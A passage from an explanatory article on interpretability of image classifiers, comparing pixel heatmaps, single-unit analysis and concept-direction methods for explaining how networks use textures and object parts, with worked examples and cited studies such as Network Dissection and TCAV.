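# How concept-based explanations recover textures and object parts that pixel heatmaps and single neurons miss

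## What are heatmaps, units and concepts in an image model?

Concept-based explanations describe how an image model works in terms of visual properties that people have words for, such as stripes, fur or wheels. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that studies why trained models produce their outputs. Two older kinds of explanation remain common. A heatmap colours the pixels of one picture by their importance for one prediction. In unit analysis, researchers examine a model's internal components, or units, one at a time and record what each responds to. In concept-based methods, they look for structure in the joint activity of many units.

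A classifier is a model that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph of a zebra in tall grass, one such classifier scores "zebra" highest. This classifier is a neural network, a chain of layers that each compute new numbers from those in the layer before. During training, a program runs labelled images through the network and gradually adjusts the weights in these computations so that the correct class scores higher. The labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million training images, name 1,000 classes. They include "zebra" but not "striped", so if the network ends up with an internal record of stripes, it is a by-product of learning to tell the classes apart.

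### From pixels to activations

A convolutional network receives the photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. It then repeats a few steps, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes layer by layer. A filter is a small square of learned weights that slides across the grid. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. A rectifier, $\text{relu}(x) = \max(x, 0)$, turns negative results into zero. Some layers also pool the responses, keeping only the largest in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid. Each filter produces its own grid of responses, called a feature map, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern.

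*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives these sizes for ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers in five stages that takes in an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Stage | Grid of positions | Numbers at each position |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 |
| Stage 1 | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Stage 2 | 56 × 56 | 256 |
| Stage 3 | 28 × 28 | 512 |
| Stage 4 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 |
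| Stage 5 | 7 × 7 | 2,048 |

As the grid gets coarser, the network uses more numbers to describe each position. In stage 5, each of the 49 positions corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels in the photograph, though the responses there also depend on pixels well outside that square. The network then averages each of the 2,048 feature maps over the 49 positions, and a last layer computes the 1,000 class scores as weighted sums of those averages.

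Filters at different depths respond to different patterns. Zeiler and Fergus took an eight-layer network, found the nine strongest responses of selected feature maps across a set of test images, and traced each response back to the pixels that caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 had maps for similar textures, such as mesh patterns, layer 4 had maps for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had maps for entire objects in varied poses. The images that produced the strongest responses in one layer 5 map seemed to have little in common, but the traced pixels showed that the map responded to the grass behind the objects. Similarly, a strong response to the image of the zebra in tall grass may come from the grass rather than the zebra.

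A vision transformer computes its class scores differently. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each of these patches holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map converts them into a vector of 768 numbers in the smallest of the three models, 1,024 in the middle one and 1,280 in the largest. The network adds a learned position code to each patch's vector and puts one extra vector, the classification token, at the front of the sequence.

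In every layer, self-attention then lets each vector take in information from all the others, and a small two-layer network transforms each vector separately. At the end, the model computes the class scores from the classification token alone. The transformer mostly has to learn the locality that convolution builds into every layer. By the later layers, the vector that began as a patch of zebra flank may carry information from anywhere in the picture. This complicates any method that treats the activity at a position as a description of the image there. In their survey, *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) find that nearly all methods for locating concepts within an image treat activity this way.

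### Units, activation vectors and directions

A unit is one neuron of a layer or, in a convolutional layer, one filter. Stage 5 of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units by this count, each with a response at all 49 positions. An activation vector lists the responses of all units in a layer, either at one image position or for the whole image. In stage 5, the zebra photograph yields 49 activation vectors of 2,048 numbers, or one such vector if the responses are averaged over all positions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead join the responses at all positions into one vector, which would have 100,352 numbers for this stage.

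A direction is a weighting of all the units in a layer. To project an activation vector $a$ on a direction $d$, one multiplies each response by its weight and adds up the products:

$$d \cdot a = d_1 a_1 + d_2 a_2 + \dots + d_m a_m$$

The result is one number that measures how strongly the pattern $d$ is present in $a$. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in the glossary of *Zoom In* that a single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

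Suppose, for example, that a layer has three units and the direction for "striped" weights them 0.6, 0.8 and 0. On the zebra's flank the activation vector is (3, 4, 0), so the projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. On a patch of another image the vector is (3, 0, 4), so the projection is 1.8. The projections differ, but unit 1 has an activation of 3 on both patches, so its activation alone can't distinguish them.

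Some units in real networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. Olah and colleagues found one in the classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They attribute such units to superposition, in which a layer stores more patterns than it has units.

### How an attribution method scores pixels

An attribution method gives each pixel or region a score for its importance to one prediction, and a heatmap is the picture of those scores. The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a model in which the score is a plain weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(I) = w^\top I + b$. There the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from a weighted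 sum, but close to a given photograph $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it, with the weights

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network, computes all these derivatives in one backward pass. For each pixel in a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. The brightest pixels in the resulting heatmap are those where a small change would alter the zebra score most.

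A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{relu}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ accounts for the whole output. A classifier's zebra score could level off in the same way, so that slightly bolder stripes would not raise it, even though removing the stripes might change the classifier's answer.

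Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a neutral baseline $x'$ such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the photograph $x$, and accumulates the gradient for each pixel $i$ along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all pixels then add up to the difference between the network's output $F$ for the photograph and its output for the baseline.

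*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then computes $\text{relu}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$. This produces a coarse map, 14 × 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, which a program can enlarge and lay over the photograph.

### Concepts: textures, parts and objects

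Researchers use the word "concept" in several senses. Lee and colleagues cite definitions of a concept as only a feature "important for the model's decision-making process", as anything natural language can describe, and as a meaningful region of an image. It is safer to start with a broad definition, in which a concept is a visual property that people can recognise across images, such as striped texture or a wheel. This definition leaves out importance because a network may hold information about a property without using it, and experiments are needed to tell whether it does.

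A computer can't use a word alone, so the analyst has to link the word to images. Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of examples, such as photographs of striped objects for "striped". The examples don't have to come from the network's training data.

A texture is a repeated local pattern without a fixed outline. Stripes can cover a zebra, a shirt or a deckchair, and a piece cut from the middle of a striped surface is still striped. Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues (2013) built the standard collection of such patterns in *Describing Textures in the Wild*, with 5,640 internet images and 47 texture words such as "striped", "dotted" and "zigzagged". They started with 98 words from earlier psychological research, dropped those that describe a surface's shape, such as "corrugated", and merged near-synonyms such as "coiled" and "spiraled". Texture in this sense differs from material, because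 leaves and marble can both be veined and some marble has no veins.

An object part is a localised piece of an object, such as a leg, an ear or a wheel. It has a typical shape, edges and a usual place relative to the other parts. A fragment of a part, such as half a wheel, no longer counts as that part. The parts together make up a whole object, such as a zebra or a car.

These categories overlap in images. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) merged several labelled collections into one, Broden, which covers 47 textures, 234 parts and 584 objects, as well as colours, materials and scenes. Broden labels parts and objects pixel by pixel, but a texture label covers a full image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". By the same logic, a pixel on the zebra's leg could be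 "zebra", "leg", "striped" and "black". It is also hard to tell from a unit's responses which category it detects, since a unit that responds to bold black-and-white stripes will respond to nearly every zebra. Olah and colleagues observe that people lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that correlates with the object.

### Three explanations of one prediction

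The zebra prediction can now be explained in three ways. A heatmap would probably show a bright area over the flank and neck. This shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to work out which property mattered, which might be the stripes, the contrast, the curve of the neck or all of these together. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own map of a cat, which easily locates the animal but is too coarse to make clear why the model answered "tiger cat". When they multiplied the map by a finer gradient image, stripes, pointed ears and eyes became visible, but the viewer still has to recognize the bright pixels as stripes. Li makes the general point in the textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts* that the importance of a single pixel usually conveys little that a person can interpret.

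A list of active units comes from inside the network. In ResNet-50, the zebra score is, apart from a constant, a weighted sum of the averaged responses of the 2,048 units in stage 5, $s = \sum_n w_n x_n$, so each unit contributes exactly $w_n x_n$. Zhou and colleagues rank units by this product and name each one after the Broden label whose outlines best match its responses. For a photograph that their classifier labelled "fishing", the top units were detectors for person, tree, river and water. For one labelled "gardening", they were person, arm, plate and potted plant. The plate looks out of place, and we can't tell from the list whether the unit responded in error or also detects things other than plates. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify groups of units that jointly represent one concept.

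A list of weighted concepts divides the same score among directions. If the zebra score weights the units in the earlier three-unit layer by 1, 1 and −1, the activation vector (3, 4, 0) adds 7 to the score, with 3 coming from unit 1 and 4 from unit 2. This vector is also 5 times the direction for "striped", and each step of length 1 along that direction raises the score by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The list of concepts therefore has one entry, "striped", with a weight of 5 × 1.4 = 7. Real activation vectors mix many directions and seldom divide this neatly, and the entries depend on which directions the analyst chose.

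In earlier layers the score is no longer a simple weighted sum, so explanations use the gradient again. A pixel heatmap uses the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. Kim and colleagues instead take the derivative along a concept activation vector, a direction learned from examples with and without the concept. This gives one number for "striped" instead of one for every pixel. They describe the task as translating between a space of quantities the network works with, such as pixel values and activations, and a space of concepts people think in.

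Neither heatmaps nor lists of units translate the network's computation into human concepts. A list of concepts does, but a direction with a familiar name can still misdescribe what the network computes. The two open questions are what a list of concepts recovers about textures and parts that heatmaps and lists of units miss, and whether that list is true of the model.

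## What does a heatmap leave out about textures and parts?

A heatmap shows which regions of an image a classifier relied on, but not which features in those regions it used. Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "zebra", one because of the stripes and the other because of the outline of the body. The stripes cover the torso and the outline runs around it, so both heatmaps can highlight the torso, especially if they are as coarse as those of Grad-CAM. Yet the classifiers may fail on different pictures, the first by labeling a striped sofa "zebra" and the second by doing the same with a white horse.

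Real classifiers pose the same problem. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) computed heatmaps for a bird classifier. The heatmap for a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, was brightest on the head, around the black eye and a red stripe. It did not show whether the colour or the shape of these features had counted, or how much the head had counted compared with the feathers. The heatmaps highlighted the head or upper body for almost every bird, whatever its species. For a model that estimates age from faces, they highlighted the eye region for a child, a young adult and an old person alike. Only an analysis of the network's internal units suggested that the evidence was large irides in the child and heavy wrinkles in the old person. Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based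 Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, give this gap as a reason to look for concepts instead.

### How a heatmap adds concepts together

The loss follows from the arithmetic of gradients. Let $h$ be the score for "zebra", and suppose for now that it depends on the image only through the strengths $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of $C$ concepts, such as "striped", "body outline" and "grass". By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient at pixel $p$ is

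$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\partial h}{\partial z_c}\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_p}$$

$\partial z_c/\partial x_p$ is how fast concept $c$ grows as the pixel gets brighter, and $\partial h/\partial z_c$ is how fast the score grows with the concept. The product of these two rates is the pixel's influence through that concept, and the heatmap contains only the sum of these products over all concepts.

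Increasing a pixel on the edge of an animal's flank by one unit might raise the "striped" score by 1.5 and the "body outline" score by 1. For a classifier that weights stripes by 2 and ignores outline, the gradient at that pixel is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 1 = 3. For a classifier that ignores stripes and weights outline by 3, the gradient is 0 × 1.5 + 3 × 1 = 3. The two heatmaps have the same value at this pixel, so a reader can't tell from that value which concept produced it.

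Influences can also cancel each other out. For example, a classifier might treat both stripes and grass as evidence for a zebra, and we can compare four pixels in the photograph.

| Pixel | Influence through "striped" | Influence through "grass" | Value in the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the flank | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Grass in the foreground | 0 | +3 | 3 |
| Edge of the flank, against the grass | +3 | −3 | 0 |
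| Empty sky | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Brightening a pixel at the edge of the zebra's flank completes a white stripe but hides a blade of grass. These two effects on the classifier's score cancel, so the heatmap gives the pixel the same value as the empty sky, even though it affects both concepts the classifier relies on.

Other attribution methods have the same problem. Integrated gradients accumulates gradients, and therefore the same sums, along a path. Grad-CAM adds up weighted feature maps and then sets negative totals to zero, so a negative contribution from one feature map can cancel a positive one from another before the heatmap is drawn. Achtibat and colleagues therefore describe a heatmap as a superposition of many processes inside the model.

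The derivation assumes that the concepts account for the whole score. In a real network, some of the score will also depend on unnamed patterns. These add another term to the sum and make the heatmap no easier to read. The split also depends on which concepts the analyst chose, so there is no single correct table of influences behind the heatmap.

### Compact parts outshine spread-out textures

Even where nothing cancels, a heatmap draws attention to compact parts. Suppose a bird's eye covers 20 pixels with a score of 3 each, and its dotted plumage covers 1,000 pixels with a score of 0.2 each. The eye is much brighter, but its scores total 60, while the plumage's total 200. Something similar seems to have happened with the flicker. Its head was brightest, but when Achtibat and colleagues divided the heatmap among concepts, the dotted texture contributed most. Viewers' attention follows the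 bright spots. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw heatmaps mentioned legs and tails more often, and colour less often, than people who did not.

Tests on a texture classifier gave similar results. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a network that identifies tree species from photographs of bark. Its developers deleted pixels from 200 images, starting with those Grad-CAM ranked most important, and tracked the classifier's score. The score averaged 0.298 during deletion, against 0.342 when pixels were deleted in random order. A lower average means that more of the important pixels were deleted early. When they inserted pixels instead, where a higher average is better, the scores were 0.476 for Grad-CAM and 0.354 for random order. They call the separation modest and attribute it to evidence that is spread across the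 trunk. If every patch of bark carries the pattern, much of it remains after the top-ranked patches are deleted.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, tested heatmaps on a detector of AI-generated photographs, whose evidence is a statistic spread over the frame rather than a compact object. They deleted the region that each heatmap highlighted and checked whether the detector's score moved more than it did for a random map. Of seventeen kinds of map, twelve beat a random map on photographs with a local edit, but only eight did on photographs that were entirely generated. No variant of Grad-CAM did on either set. The drop from twelve to eight fits the idea that heatmaps work poorly when the evidence is diffuse, although the two sets of images also differ in other ways. The result also depended on the detector, since no map beat a random one with an earlier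 version that labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs real.

### The caption experiment

Heatmaps are hard to check because nobody can look up what evidence a network relied on. Annotators can outline the zebra in a photograph, but *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that the network may rely on the surroundings, so we can't reliably judge a map by how closely it matches the outline. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by training networks whose evidence they could work out approximately.

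Kim and colleagues took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. A noise level between 0 and 1 set the probability that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct one. At 0, every picture of a cab contained the word "cab", and at 0.3 about 30% of the captions were wrong. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level. A network could learn to classify by the picture, the caption or both, so they tested each one on photographs without captions. Accuracy would stay high only if the network had relied on the picture rather than the caption.

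Kim and colleagues computed the concept scores from two kinds of direction in the network's activations. They learned one from the images of each class and the other from captions in pictures whose remaining pixels they had shuffled. A concept's score is the share of a class's images for which moving the activations slightly along the concept's direction would raise the class score. These scores closely followed the results of the accuracy test. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption at every noise level, and the picture's concept score was high. For cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate without captions, and the picture's concept score also rose with the noise.

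Kim and colleagues then showed heatmaps from the same experiment to 50 online workers. They used the networks with 0% and 100% noise and two attribution methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of class and method, all about the same network. In each task, they looked at four images with their heatmaps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption on ten-point scales, then rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

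The heatmaps correctly showed workers which concept was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half of the conditions, the workers either rated the wrong concept as more important or saw no significant difference. For cabs with 0% noise, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network had relied mostly on the picture. Workers were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two attribution methods conveyed the right concept, the other did not, so a worker comparing them could not have known which to believe.

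The study was small, with three classes, two noise levels and two attribution methods, and it did not test Grad-CAM. The accuracy test also only approximates ground truth, since a network trained on captioned photographs might fail on uncaptioned ones just because they look unfamiliar. The comparison favoured the concept scores, because Kim and colleagues supplied the two relevant concepts and read the scores themselves, while the workers had to interpret pictures.

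A caption occupies its own strip of the image, so the workers were judging *where* the evidence was, which heatmaps should show well. Their poor results show that people can misread a heatmap even then. The experiment did not test whether people can tell stripes from outline when both lie on the same torso, and the chain rule gives reason to expect that to be harder. Achtibat and colleagues later ran a similar study with a black border instead of a caption. People shown integrated gradients did little better than chance, while those shown Grad-CAM did somewhat better.

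### Do heatmaps depend on the model at all?

One possible reason for such misreadings is that some heatmaps reflect the photograph more than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputed the heatmap after each step. They used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. A heatmap that explains the network should change drastically when random weights replace what the network learned.

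In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network had learned nothing about digits that would carry over to new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The results varied widely between attribution methods.

| Attribution method | What happened to its heatmaps |
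|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each rectifier | Barely changed when the weights were random, and still looked plausible with shuffled labels |
| Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the previous two | Barely changed when the weights were random |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |

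Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to bring out the stripes and pointed ears of a tiger cat. The method's maps hardly change when the classifier's weights are randomized, so the stripes may come from the photograph rather than from anything the classifier learned.

Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image and involves no trained model. They show how this can arise in a network with one 3 × 3 filter $w$, a rectifier and a final sum. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the borders, the gradient is

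$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

In a uniform area, neighbouring positions have the same values of $a$, so all the pixels there get the same gradient. At an edge, the values of $a$ differ, and so does the gradient. Even an untrained filter therefore produces a heatmap that shows edges, including the many in a zebra's coat.

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, answered an earlier version of this work in *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They object that the comparison ignored the signs of the pixel scores and counted black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and always score zero when the baseline is black. With the signs restored, the correlation between the maps of the trained and the randomised network fell to zero. When the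 signs were ignored but the black pixels left out, it fell to about 0.4, the same as when the image is multiplied by random numbers. Part of what a viewer sees in such a map is therefore the image itself. Sundararajan and Taly add that they have not shown such methods to be trustworthy, only that this test did not show them to be untrustworthy.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the failed sanity check to the choice of task. In a picture of a single digit, the digit is the only thing a heatmap could sensibly highlight, so a trained and an untrained network may produce similar maps even if the heatmap method works. They built tasks in which the correct map is known in advance. In one, each image paired two smaller pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation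 both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both pictures for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original check, therefore did as well on this task as plain gradients, which had passed. This shows that the original result depended partly on the images, though not that guided backpropagation's maps of ordinary photographs are reliable.

The test can also give bad heatmaps high scores. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that heatmaps of pure noise score very well, because two unrelated noise images never look alike. They also show that randomising the upper layers preserves much of the network's behaviour. Units with strong responses below the randomised layers tend to keep contributing strongly to the output, and in a ResNet some of the signal bypasses a randomised layer.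 A faithful heatmap, one that matches what the model computes, should therefore stay partly the same. When they replaced the highlighted patches of an image with blurred copies, guided backpropagation identified influential regions better than plain gradients did. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether a heatmap responds to the model, not to rank heatmaps.

Researchers still use the test with that caveat. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that randomizing the last three layers of the VGG16 network left maps from the attribution method SplitLRP almost identical, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. The Grad-CAM maps in *BarkNet-Lite*, by contrast, became nearly uniform.

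A related check changes the class label instead of the weights. *CASE* (2025) shows that popular attribution methods often produce nearly identical heatmaps for different labels on the same image. By the chain rule, the maps for two classes share the terms $\partial z_c/\partial x_p$ and differ only in the weights $\partial h/\partial z_c$, so the same edges and parts can dominate both. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) offers a remedy in which the labels compete for each pixel, and the maps then change much more when the model's weights are randomized.

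Neither Yona and Greenfeld nor Binder and colleagues dispute that a heatmap must depend on the model to explain it. But even plain gradients meet this requirement, and they still give only the sum over concepts.

### What heatmaps do well

A heatmap shows which regions of one image affected one prediction. Kim and colleagues consider this a limitation, because anyone who wants to know how a network recognises cats in general has to inspect one map after another. If the ears are brighter in one cat picture than in another, it is hard to say how much ears matter for the class. However, someone who has to explain a single surprising prediction does need to know which regions of that image affected it. The espresso task suggests that a heatmap can show this well when the possible causes lie in different places. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes attribution methods as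 useful for triage, debugging and first audits, but insufficient on their own for explaining the internal computation.

A heatmap also requires only the model and the image, not a list of concepts. To test whether a network uses "striped", an analyst has to think of stripes first and collect examples, and can easily miss a concept that nobody thought to test. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a safe. An analyst might have tested for metal, a dial or a heavy door, but the heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, where there was a watermark. The researchers had to look at the units inside the network to find out that it was responding to the white strokes of written characters.

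## Are textures and parts carried by single units or by groups of units?

To interpret a network's units, an analyst needs to know whether the network stores concepts in a local or a distributed code. In a local code, each concept has its own unit, so a unit for "striped" responds to stripes and to little else. In a distributed code, a concept shows up only in the joint activity of several units, each of which may also help represent other things. Researchers did most of the work on this question between 2013 and 2018, using convolutional networks such as AlexNet (2012) and VGG-16 (2014), and their results may not carry over to vision transformers.

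### Single units against random mixtures

Szegedy, Zaremba et al. (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, questioned interpreting units one at a time. Researchers usually collected the images that most strongly activated a unit and looked for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions. They drew a random weighting $v$ of all units in a layer and collected the images with the largest projection $v \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$. In both a handwritten-digit network and the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, the images for random directions looked as coherent as those for single units. They suggested that semantic information lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

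However, they judged the images by eye and looked only at the strongest responses. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) point out that even if the ten images with the strongest response all show cats, we still don't know how the filter responds to other cats. Similarly, the few images that score highest along a random direction might look alike even if the direction doesn't track any concept across the rest.

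Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score over a whole probe dataset, meaning a set of images for finding or testing concepts in a trained model. They built Broden, the merged image collection described earlier, for this purpose. It has 1,197 labels in all, with an average of 854 example images for a part and 140 for a texture. The method scores one unit $k$ against one concept $c$ in four steps:

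1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region $M_k(x)$ where the response reaches $T_k$.
4. Compare this region with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label $c$, adding up the pixels over all relevant images.

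The score is the intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a wheel covers 300 pixels, the unit marks 100, and 80 of these lie on the wheel. The two regions together cover 320 pixels, so the score is 80/320 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and they name it after its best-scoring label. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass it when they share 8% of their area. Other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of the networks stable. To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count the different concepts its units match.

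They then used this score to test random directions. They took the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and multiplied every activation vector by a random rotation matrix $Q$, which made each of the 256 numbers a random mixture of all the original units. The rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose $Q^\top$ restores the original vector for the later layers. Yet the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

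In an extended version of the study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts dropped in both. They also retrained the upper layers of the places network twice, reaching 51.7% accuracy with rotated activations and 51.9% with the originals. The classifier therefore works about as well with mixtures of units as with the original units, although far fewer of the mixtures match a concept that people can name.

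One of their examples helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues saw no difference between single units and random mixtures of units. For "head", the image patches that most strongly activate a random mixture look consistent, but over the whole dataset the mixture overlaps with heads less than the best single unit does.

Training also affects how closely single units match concepts. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's responses, accuracy rose slightly, from about 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of matched concepts fell considerably. They suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

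### What random rotation can't rule out

Bau and colleagues weighed two hypotheses. Under the first, most directions in the activation space match some concept, so units match concepts only because they are directions too. Under the second, matching directions are rare, and training aligns them with the units. The 80% drop is strong evidence against the first, but it does not show that each concept has its own unit, since a concept might match a particular direction that combines several units.

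The rotation test can't rule out that a small group of units carries a concept. The cosine of the angle between two directions is near 1 if they are similar and near 0 if they are unrelated. In a layer with 256 units, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one is typically around $1/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.06$, and even the closest of 256 random axes usually reaches only about 0.2. Suppose the direction for "striped" weights five units equally, so that its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. Any of the five would match stripes better than the rotated axes do, so a random rotation would lower the score for stripes even though no single unit carries the concept.

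The direction therefore has to be learned. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) learn a rotation without concept labels. They search for one after which each image position strongly activates very few axes, ideally one. On several convolutional networks, this produced axes that people can interpret. So a rotation can destroy or improve the match between axes and concepts, depending on how it is chosen.

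### How many filters an object needs

Agrawal and colleagues had already learned such weightings for whole objects. They first looked for "grandmother cells", neuroscience's term for neurons that respond only to one specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to all cats and to nothing else, so it would have high recall (the share of cats it detects) and high precision (the share of its detections that are cats). Average precision summarises both over all thresholds. Only a few of the 20 object classes in a standard collection, including bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a conv5 filter that came close to being a grandmother cell.

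For each class they then trained a linear classifier on all 256 filters, ranked the filters by the size of their weights, and trained new classifiers on only the top few. The number of filters needed varied widely.

| Object class | Filters for 50% of full performance | Filters for 90% of full performance |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
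| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

These numbers are upper limits, because ranking by weight may not find the smallest set of filters that would work. They also don't show whether each part is carried by a single filter or by a group. Representing a cow may take many filters because a cow has many parts and looks different from each side. If one filter responded only to horns and another only to hooves, "cow" would have a distributed code made up of local codes for its parts.

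Researchers disagreed for years about whether single units detect objects. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on AlexNet and examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that others had described as object detectors. Even the most selective units missed many images of their object, responded to many images without it, or both. Gale and colleagues conclude that precision alone makes units look far more selective than they are. In the same year, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reported units that match "tree" in a network trained only to classify scenes, without labels for trees. The two findings are compatible because a unit can overlap with trees better than with any other label and still miss most trees.

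### Clusters as part detectors

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, tested groups of filters on object parts. They ran photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time through VGG-16 and collected activation vectors of 512 numbers, each from a single image position, after the fourth pooling step. They scaled every vector to length 1 and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that places a set number of centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. After merging similar clusters, they had 176 clusters for cars.

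A cluster becomes a part detector when one measures how far the activation vector $a$ at a new position lies from the cluster's centre $c$. Because $a$ has length 1,

$$\lVert a - c \rVert^2 = 1 + \lVert c \rVert^2 - 2\, c \cdot a$$

The first two terms are the same for every position, so a small distance means a large projection on $c$. The centre of a cluster therefore acts as a direction. The scaling was critical for the clusters, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the direction of an activation vector, rather than its length, carries the visual information. An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues supports a similar idea. They replaced every positive response in conv5 with 1, which kept only which filters were active and where. The average precision of a classifier for the 20 object classes fell only from 65.6% to 60.8%.

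Wang and colleagues tested the clusters on a dataset that marks the positions of parts such as headlights. For each part, they picked the cluster with the highest average precision and compared it with the best single filter. They also trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of the parts as an upper bound.

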